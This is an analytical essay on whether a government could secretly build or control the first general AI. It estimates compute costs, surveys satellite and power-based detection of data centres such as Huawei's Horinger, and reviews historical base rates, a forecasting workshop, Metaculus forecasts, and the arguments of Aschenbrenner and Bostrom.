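Comparing AI to the atomic bomb is popular in Washington. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for War on the Rocks, that such analogies are misleading policymakers. One difference is that a president who launches a nuclear weapon causes the destruction directly, while a company that releases an AI model puts it in the hands of millions of people, some of whom may misuse it. Gibbons does think the analogy is a useful warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or a chief executive.

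Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to the Manhattan Project as a model because AGI would have thousands of uses, whereas a bomb has one. They would prefer something like the Apollo programme, which cost a similar share of GDP but was public and run by civilians. They argue that a secret military project would make people distrust AI, and that a race to build power stations and data centres would favour China. They also want the government to fund approaches that companies neglect.

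These arguments are mainly about what a government should do, and governments sometimes act unwisely. The point about many uses matters more for a forecast, because a technology that is useful in thousands of businesses will usually attract private money. GPS is an exception. It is useful to farmers, hikers and delivery drivers, but the US military built it. A company would have had to launch about two dozen satellites before it could offer most customers a reliable service.

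State programmes have had an advantage more because no one else would pay for a project before it was finished than because the technology lacked civilian uses. Half an atomic bomb is worthless, and a quarter of a satellite network is nearly worthless. It also helped when the state employed most of the specialists, as in cryptography, or could own the scarce materials, as with uranium. Where the remaining problems were clear, the state could then spend money to solve them faster.

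The problems in AI are now fairly clear and the equipment is scarce, but companies own most of that equipment and employ most of the specialists. They can also sell AI long before it is general. To build general AI first, a government would probably have to take over the companies' work or find a way to do without it.

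## Could a government build one in secret today?

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model it used to announce "the AGI era", on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). A government secretly trying to get ahead of the companies would probably need a machine at least that large, so Astra is a reasonable starting point for estimating the budget.

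OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of 100,000 GPUs, meaning individual chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* took Nvidia's chief executive to mean 100,000 racks of servers. But a rack of this type holds 72 chips, and 7.2 million chips would need about 15 gigawatts, far more than New York City uses on average.

### The bill

One of these chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 74% for the other equipment in and around the servers:

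100,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 ≈ 209,000 kW, or 209 megawatts.

That is close to the 206 megawatts that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives for two of the site's eight buildings. Each of the two holds about 50,000 chips, and together they have as much computing power as about 255,000 of Nvidia's older H100s.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Power for the whole site | 147 megawatts per building, including cooling | 294 megawatts |
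| Chips, servers and buildings | $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment | $7.8 billion |
| Electricity | Full power all year at $70 per megawatt-hour | $0.2 billion a year |
| Staff | 500 researchers and engineers at $2 million each, 1,000 others at $200,000 | $1.2 billion a year |

The staff figures are guesses. The prediction-market question *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as expecting a core team of "a few hundred researchers". Doubling the staff would barely change the total cost of about $9 billion in the first year. The US Navy paid about $13 billion for the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. The Pentagon's budget is more than $800 billion a year, and China's official defence budget was about $250 billion in 2025.

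But that pays for a single run, with no experiments or failures. At the end of 2025, OpenAI devoted half of its computing to research. Matching that half would take a gigawatt of power and 3.4 times as much equipment as the Astra run, and the equipment would cost about $27 billion. That is about a quarter of the American intelligence agencies' combined budget in 2024, which was about $106 billion, but the government could find the money.

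The government would also have to keep spending. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site that matched the largest one today would have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest one in two years.

The great national projects cost much more than $27 billion. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, at 0.4% of GDP, would each cost about $100 billion a year today. Berg and Ho give 0.8% for Apollo in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), counting everything NASA spent at the peak. They calculate that a project this large, with the companies' chips pooled in one organisation, could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. In 100 days it could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 400 times as many as Grok 4's training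 took.

Berg and Ho estimate the power requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, which looks too low. They base this on servers drawing 40% of their rated power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the figure for training at about 80%, which would double the requirement to 15 gigawatts. Either way, the project could hardly be secret, because the government would be taking most of the country's AI chips from the companies that use them.

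### Who owns the machines

Governments used to have the best computers for this kind of work. Epoch AI found that private companies' share of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracks rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity was growing 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold, so public capacity was falling by a third each year relative to private capacity. If the trend continued, the public share fell from 20% in 2025 to about 14% in 2026.

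The US Department of Energy has tried to catch up. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A smaller machine called Equinox, with 10,000 chips, was due in the first half of 2026. Solstice would be about as powerful as the cluster that trained Astra, but Nvidia and Oracle are building it with the department, and companies are to share the investment and the computing time. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI is preparing to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor.

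Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California already has a very large computer, El Capitan, for classified work on nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI, which gives it about a sixth of the Astra cluster's computing power. The government keeps the work secret, but the machine's existence is public knowledge and its makers advertised it.

The largest AI data centres that Epoch AI knows of all belong to companies. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is the largest, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, followed by sites owned by Amazon, Oracle and Meta.

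### What would give it away

How well a detection method works depends on who is using it. A foreign government can photograph a building from space without permission, but it can't easily find out how much electricity the building uses. The country's own government can get that information, but it may be the one hiding the machine.

Satellite images can show a large AI data centre's rows of cooling units, backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI uses the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the building must get rid of, and therefore how much power its computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost the same figure.

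The method can go badly wrong. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval 30% to 79%), so a site's absence from it is very weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

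Whether a government could hide a site depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a government might be able to hide a site with even 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult.

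**Power.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts on average, according to Parshall. The operator could hide that demand behind the meter of a factory that already used at least five times as much. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough, mostly refineries, steel mills and similar plants that regulators know well. By the same rule, an Astra-sized cluster would need a host using almost 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

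A government could generate the electricity itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough to power 100,000 H100 chips. The chips would still give off heat, which infrared cameras might detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) says that underwater sites would be particularly hard to find.

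A government could also split the training among many small sites that work separately and exchange results from time to time. With 16 H100s at each, matching the Astra cluster would take about 16,000 sites, each using as much electricity as 20 American homes. In British Columbia, cannabis growers once stole power at about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The utility compared the electricity entering each part of the grid with what its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A government could tell its own utilities not to investigate, but it would still have to rent space for 16,000 sites or use a very large number of buildings it already owned.

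By the end of 2025, AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s had been sold, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. A secret cluster the size of Astra would need about a quarter of those, so sales records alone can't rule one out. But the records make a secret cluster ten times that size very unlikely, unless a known owner is helping to conceal it.

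A Soviet physicist guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb when he noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission. A similar silence would be harder to interpret today, because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and a researcher who stops publishing has probably just joined one of them. It would be more suspicious if 200 well-known people left OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a few months and none of them would name their new employer.

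The researchers aren't the only ones who know. A data centre needs electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, and Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a carefully divided state project would involve many people who could talk. Suppose that each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n people is then

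1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 86% for 2,000 people but only 18% for 200. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a leak may reach a foreign spy instead of a newspaper.

A government also wouldn't have to keep its programme secret for ever. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists four secret nuclear efforts that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, some of which had gone on for years before they were found. Oracle and its partners took only about 16 months to get the first building at Abilene from cleared land to full operation, so an AI programme might be finished before anyone found it.

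### Horinger, measured from outside

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The company hasn't published how much AI compute is there, but Cottier and Bye (2026) worked it out mostly from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out. Four completed buildings elsewhere on the campus have dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 megawatts of computers.

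Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to judge which of the four buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when an object moves because the satellite records different colours at different moments. One image seems to show water vapour above a tower. Three of the buildings show such signs, and the paper puts their computing equipment at about 170 megawatts, after allowing for partly empty racks.

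Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. This is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and about a third of the capacity of the Astra cluster.

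The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of about four. That range is too wide for close comparisons, but it does show that Horinger isn't a Chinese equivalent of Colossus.

Horinger was never a secret, though. Officials held a ceremony when construction began, and the local government announced the completion of a building in September 2026. Cottier and Bye have shown that outsiders can measure a site once they know where it is, but not that they could find one under a mountain with a river carrying away its heat.

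### How a programme might stay hidden

The easiest place to hide a secret cluster is probably inside a known one. Set against the 71% of the world's AI compute that the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025, the Astra cluster would have been

255,000 ÷ (0.71 × 20,200,000) ≈ 1.8%

of their combined fleets. Satellites would show another ordinary data centre, the sales records would name a legitimate buyer, and Epoch AI admits that it often can't tell who is using a building. Intelligence agencies already buy classified cloud services from some of these companies. A few executives and a larger number of engineers would have to know about the arrangement, and the company would lose the use of chips that it could rent to customers. Otherwise most of the usual traces would disappear.

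A better algorithm could make the cluster unnecessary. Suppose that a secret team wanted to match the Astra run with the equivalent of only 10,000 H100s, around the size at which satellites become unreliable. Its methods would have to be about 25 times as efficient. Parshall uses an estimate that public methods become three times as efficient each year, and since

3^2.9 ≈ 25,

the team would need to be about three years ahead of everyone else. That isn't absurd, since GCHQ once had such a lead in cryptography, but thousands of people outside government now work on making AI training cheaper. They also test their ideas on large numbers of chips. A team with 10,000 would find it hard to discover which tricks still worked in bigger models.

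A government could instead steal a model that someone else has trained. A model's weights take up a few terabytes at most, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying them trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. This claim supports the report's case for a larger government role in protecting them, so it may be overstated, but the risk is real.

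Stealing a model would save a government the cost of training it, but not of running it. If the stolen model were already a general machine intelligence, the government wouldn't have built the first one. It could still be first if it stole a model that fell just short and developed it the rest of the way. The state would then control a machine built almost entirely from a company's work.

AI may also make secrets easier to keep by replacing people who might reveal them. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that AI research will need fewer humans than earlier secret projects did. At the invented leak rate above, cutting a programme's staff from 2,000 to 200 would reduce its yearly risk of exposure from 86% to 18%. The programme would still need guards and technicians, as well as chips to run the AI researchers.

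A secret programme would also need models good enough to do the research, and companies have the best publicly known models. If it relied on those, it would at first be following the companies. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers another objection, that training powerful models may require contact with customers. So far, it looks as though having no customers would hinder a secret programme but not stop it.

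### No evidence, or evidence of none?

There is no public evidence of a secret state programme at the frontier. This is more reassuring for some kinds of programme than for others. The figures below start from a 10% chance that each kind exists and apply Bayes' rule. The middle column is a rough judgement.

| Kind of secret programme | Chance of leaving no public trace | Chance that it exists, given no trace |
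|---|---:|---:|
| New campus with a million chips | 5% | 0.6% |
| Astra-sized cluster inside commercial data centres | 60% | 6% |
| Small team with a much better algorithm | 90% | 9% |

The lack of evidence is a good reason to think the new campus doesn't exist, but it is almost no reason to doubt that the small team does. Any doubt about the team has to be based on how hard its task would be. It would need to be three years ahead of the rest of the world, so a starting figure of 10% is on the high side.

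### An American programme

The United States has the chips, the money and the cloud companies, but it would be a hard place to keep construction secret. Local governments publish permits, listed companies have to report large contracts, and journalists follow data centres closely. Building on a military base would avoid some of this. *Memos to the President*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project in January 2025, proposed putting an AGI cluster on a military base, under a general, partly because permits would be quicker. The think tank also complained that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme. Its staff know many people in government, so the complaint is modest evidence that there was no large secret programme at the time either.

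American agencies also behave like customers of AI companies. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks until the company and the department fell out in early 2026. Amazon and the software company Palantir supplied the systems Claude ran on. The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, gives more than a million users access to commercial models for unclassified work.

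An agency with something better might keep it from ordinary staff and let them go on using Claude. One practical reason is that a model trained on many secrets might reveal them to people who shouldn't know them. Most agencies avoid this by letting a commercial model look up only the documents that a particular analyst is allowed to read. According to German, an earlier report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data drew immediate criticism. Adding secret data to a company's model would be a much smaller project than building a general intelligence from scratch.

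It seems unlikely, perhaps a few per cent, that there is a secret American programme near the frontier. If there is one, it is probably using a company's data centres with the company's knowledge.

### A Chinese programme

China could hide a programme more easily. Its government controls the press and can tell local officials not to publish permits, and the country has plenty of electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better reporting on who uses AI chips, Washington can't know what China is doing with its compute. China also has at least two state-backed institutes in Beijing that openly pursue AGI, so a secret programme could draw on experienced people.

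China's government would have difficulty getting enough chips in secret. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, China had the equivalent of about 1.12 million H100s at the end of 2025. An Astra-sized cluster would take 23% of them, and matching OpenAI's research compute would take 78%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies would certainly notice the loss of that many chips. Smuggled chips and foreign data centres could add to the total, but outsiders don't know by how much.

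Domestic production won't end the shortage soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, partly because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

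Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. The computing equipment at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene. A copy of the Astra cluster built like Horinger would need about 535 megawatts for its computers alone. It would also need more than a third of all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

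## How likely is a government to control the first one?

A government could control the first general machine intelligence without running a secret laboratory. It could hire a company to build the machine, merge several companies' projects or seize a half-trained model. Forecasts of government control that allow for all these routes range from about 10% to 35%, though one former OpenAI researcher thinks some kind of government project is inevitable.

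### How often has the US government controlled big inventions?

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of past technologies that resemble AGI because they have many uses, have both peaceful and military uses, or were ambitious goals that scientists openly set themselves. A slightly modified version of the list has 27.5 inventions from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. The US government controlled 7.7 of these, or 28%, if control means making at least half of the important decisions about developing and using the invention. The counts aren't whole numbers because some inventions had several developers.

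| Innovations | Total | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costly projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A project counts as costly if the same share of today's GDP would come to more than a billion dollars. AI is certainly costly, and relations between the United States and China are tense, so both comparisons favour a figure above 28%. Giving each costly project three times the weight of a cheaper one produces

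(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) ≈ 31%.

These samples are very small. If a company had controlled just one of the three costly government projects, the rate for costly projects would have been 25%, about the same as for cheaper ones. Comparing war with peace also roughly means comparing 1914 to 1991 with all other years, so something else about the twentieth century might explain the difference.

Some readers objected to how the list assigns control. It treats the aeroplane as private, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. It also assigns the government no share of decoding the human genome, although the government started, directed and largely paid for the Human Genome Project. Assigning both entirely to the government would raise the overall rate of government control from 28% to 35%. Readers also complained that the list was arbitrary.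 It includes both the broad field of nanotechnology and one particular way of making a virus infect new hosts, and it includes the standard model of physics but not relativity.

The reply was that most of the omissions were due to lack of time and that the labels should be reasonable on average. The Wright brothers had no government affiliation when they invented the aeroplane. One critic answered that by the same reasoning AI must be private, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks with little government involvement. The US Navy funded Rosenblatt's work, so the example was a poor one, but the objection is still good because whoever controls an early invention may have no control over the version that matters.

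The list's mixture of early discoveries and large engineering projects is a fair comparison because nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific discovery, an enormous increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. If the decisive step is scale, the costly projects are the better guide, but there are only eight of them.

### The forecasting workshop

The AIR-10 workshop, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, is the most careful attempt so far to estimate how likely government control is. In 2025, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

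The organisers asked them to imagine that somebody in the United States develops AIR-10, a system that speeds up AI research tenfold, by the end of 2035. They then asked for the probability that it comes from a government-led project, in which the state decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

This definition is strict, but a government could meet it without employing any AI researchers. If the president could halt a company's training run and the law required the company to hand over the finished model, the government could be leading the project even if it looked much like an ordinary commercial one to the people working on it.

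The workshop followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and forecast again. The organisers averaged the final answers and didn't press anyone to agree.

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups.

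| Group | Share led by the government |
|---|---:|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| Technologies with uses across the economy | 40% |
| Past AI systems | 23% |

Most of these rates are far above 28%, partly because the organisers left out technologies developed wholly or partly abroad, such as nanotechnology and the Human Genome Project. Leaving them out makes sense for a question that assumes an American invention. But three of the groups cover the same kinds of technology as the list of 27.5, so the two sets of figures are not independent evidence.

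A statistical tool that gave the five groups equal weight put the probability of a government-led project at 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The participants settled on much lower median forecasts, which averaged 34%, with 90% intervals that averaged 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

For the 90% interval, the organisers told participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's probability. An interval of 11% to 61% means that the participants thought better information could change the forecast a great deal.

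Eight of the 11 forecasters raised their forecasts after seeing the historical data, but mostly by small amounts, and those who started with low forecasts generally still had low ones at the end. Four expected the government to support private companies instead of replacing them. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had organised anything. Three expected officials to buy the system after a company had built it. But three thought that a Chinese challenge could push the government to start its own project.

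I would expect the reasons based on speed to matter less for a more general machine than AIR-10.

One participant thought companies would pass the AIR-10 threshold without attracting the government's attention, because faster AI research doesn't frighten people the way a new weapon would. Officials might react only to a later system, so the 34% could be too low for "Competent AGI" or for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

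### Five ways for a government to lead

The participants also divided their 34% among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | What would happen | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company willingly builds the system under contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | State staff build it from beginning to end | 4% |
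| Nationalisation | The state takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The state forces one company to build it | 3% |

A consortium would let the government use people from several companies without favouring one of them. It might also need little public money, because the companies already have the chips. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. But the companies are fierce rivals, and two participants doubted that they could work together well. The figure for this category is high partly because the category is very broad.

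A single company might accept a government contract because it wants to build the system anyway and would welcome the money. It might also fear harsher treatment if it refused. But Congress would probably have to approve the spending, and the other companies would lobby against it.

Officials are most likely to nationalise a company's model after seeing what it can do, but by then the company has built it, so the case no longer counts as government-led. Seizing it earlier would require them to recognise an important training run before it finished. Many of the staff might also resign.

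The classic picture of a government AGI, in which a state laboratory builds the machine itself, gets only 4%, and that includes cases where the state nationalises a company before beginning the decisive project. Four participants pointed out that government laboratories are far behind the companies in chips and especially in talent. Consortia, contracts and compulsion account for 26 of the 34 percentage points, and company employees would probably do much of the work in all three.

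Some of this apparent break with the past is only a difference in labels. It looks like a break because government employees finished about six of the 7.7 inventions that the government controlled in the earlier count. But that count treats Manhattan Project scientists as government employees, while the workshop's organisers call the project a consortium.

If there were a government-led project, the participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. The probability of a military or intelligence project is therefore

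0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 16%.

Participants who favoured the military mentioned the Pentagon's large budget and said national security would probably be the reason for any project. Those who favoured a civilian agency noted that the Department of Energy has more powerful computers, and that military control might exclude foreign researchers. The military or intelligence share averaged 77% in the historical cases, but the organisers hadn't calculated this in time for the workshop.

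The probability of a secret programme is a separate figure, because the Pentagon could announce its project publicly and a civilian department could keep one classified, as the Department of Energy does with much of its work on nuclear weapons. The same arithmetic gives 0.04 × 0.46, or about 2%, for a military or intelligence laboratory that builds the whole system itself.

### A lower forecast

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, think government control is much less likely. When the workshop's organisers checked, the forecast was a 13% chance that a government project would produce the first "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world profoundly. In July 2025 the forecast on what appears to be the same question, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), was 15% for a government and 76% for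 a for-profit group. The options added up to 106%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

A separate question on the site is whether the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. The forecast was 11% in both July 2025 and July 2026. Over that year, the forecast for a for-profit corporation fell from 90% to 87%.

The gap between 11% and 34% is larger than it looks because the Metaculus question covers governments everywhere, whereas the workshop assumed that the system would be American. Being "part of a government project" also seems easier than meeting both of the workshop's conditions. But the workshop's question ruled out anything after 2035, and participants had three hours to think about how a government might take control. Metaculus forecasters may have considered only a government laboratory.

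Neither the Metaculus forecasters nor the workshop participants have much of a track record on this kind of question. The forecasters may have to wait decades to find out who was right, so they have little reason to revisit old answers. The workshop had only 11 people, and several had worked in government, which may have made a government project seem more plausible to them.

Forecasts about which company will build the first AGI also don't show whether a government will control it. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. If OpenAI built the first AGI under a government contract, people who predicted OpenAI and people who predicted government control could both be right.

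### The argument that the state must take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that there will be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and superintelligence to make existing weapons obsolete. He compares leaving such a technology to a start-up with letting Uber improvise an atomic bomb, and thinks officials will refuse to do so once they believe superintelligence is that powerful.

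Part of Aschenbrenner's argument is about theft. A company can lock its doors and encrypt its files, but he doubts that any company can resist the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Proper protection would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, limiting their freedom to leave and guarding the data centres. Only a government could do much of this. He thinks Washington might finally act if it discovered that China had infiltrated the American laboratories.

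He also worries that a chief executive with a superintelligent system might be able to overthrow the government. Companies' special governance arrangements have a poor record: OpenAI's board lost control within days of trying to dismiss Sam Altman. Armies, courts and elected governments are imperfect, but they have centuries of practice at controlling powerful weapons. Finally, he expects competition to push companies through the most dangerous period too fast, with decisions to make every week and regulators unable to keep up.

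These are mostly reasons why a government *should* take over, and governments often don't do what they should. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, and he supports it with precedents. In early March 2020 many American officials were still playing down Covid, but within weeks Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in initial research funding, and the full effort began more than two years after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt.

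The Covid example is good evidence that Washington can spend huge sums suddenly, but weaker evidence that it takes control. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed their vaccine themselves, and the American government was a customer, ordering 100 million doses to be paid for on delivery. That would not have been a government-led project under the workshop's definition.

Aschenbrenner writes that the government project need not involve literal nationalisation, and that laboratories might "voluntarily" merge or work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. This makes his prediction more plausible but harder to test, because almost any close partnership might count as "some form" of project.

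### The argument for private companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same defence companies, and sees no obvious need for the state to own the company that builds AGI. The American government gets advanced fighter aircraft from Lockheed Martin without owning it. Instead, the government is the company's main customer, decides who gets security clearances, restricts foreign ownership and puts inspectors in the factories.

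The disagreement is more about who decides than about ownership. The workshop's organisers cite Lockheed Martin developing a fighter for the air force as an example of a government-led project. Officials decide whether the programme continues, and the air force gets the aircraft. In Bostrom's model, the company would choose what to develop and whom to sell it to. The government could ban dangerous products or order a pause, but it would promise not to seize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it.

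People and governments all over the world, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country. Bostrom favours this because property law has been tested much more than any institution that governments might invent for AGI, and because rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. A rival government with a stake in the profits might also be a little less desperate to win the race itself, though Bostrom doesn't expect this to stop China's own efforts.

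He disputes the idea that a national project would be more democratic. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in an AGI project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is around 0.90 to 0.92. That isn't a large difference, and open share sales would do little for people with no savings. But the comparison favours a national project by assuming that Americans would really control it. During the Manhattan Project, even the vice-president, Harry Truman, didn't know about the bomb until Roosevelt died.

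There is also a simpler economic argument against state control, which doesn't depend on Bostrom's scheme. Competing companies can try different approaches and lose their own investors' money when they are wrong. A single state project has to choose, as Japan's ministry did when it committed itself to logic programming for ten years. Suppose that five laboratories try independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is

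1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Merging the leading laboratories into one state project makes sense only if it would have a better chance of success than the separate laboratories have between them. These laboratories use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so competition produces less variety than it would if they worked independently. If everyone already knows what to do and only needs more chips, one merged project could well be faster. The economic case therefore favours private companies most while the remaining problems are unclear, and shifts towards a state project as they become routine.

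Bostrom recognises that his model would be harder to maintain if AI improved very quickly. New regulations take months or years, so the company and the government might need regular meetings with a task force, officials working inside the company or even a formal partnership. If this cooperation went far enough, the government would in effect be leading the project. Politicians would also be tempted to target an AGI company, because it might make enormous profits, employ few voters and be blamed for millions of lost jobs.

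The industry has moved somewhat towards Bostrom's model since he wrote. Anthropic, for example, has sold shares to the public. The more people and pension funds own such companies, the more opposition a government would face if it tried to take one over without generous compensation.

### What Washington has actually done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Such a programme could have met the workshop's definition if the contracts had let officials control the training and keep the model. But the commission has no power to create one, and Congress hasn't publicly funded one.

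The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closer in one respect. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' computers with the government's scientific data, train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. If the department itself trains and keeps a model, both conditions are met for that model. But the mission aims at discoveries in areas such as energy and materials, not at general machine intelligence or a tenfold acceleration of AI research, and it relies heavily on companies' technology.

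The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI met neither condition. They gave the military access to models, but the companies still decided what to train and when.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 is more revealing. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise government orders. When Anthropic still refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic went to court.

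The argument was about how to use a finished model, so this wasn't a government-led project. But it does show that officials will consider compulsion, which several workshop participants thought politically unrealistic. Officials could walk away because other companies were willing to supply them. If only one company had been far ahead, they might have tried harder to compel it.

The administration isn't consistently opposed to state ownership either. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. But it didn't take a board seat, so it gained ownership with little control, which is almost the reverse of what the workshop was asking about.

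The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its name is misleading because it sounds most like the project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed a few days before the announcement, that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The week before the announcement, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

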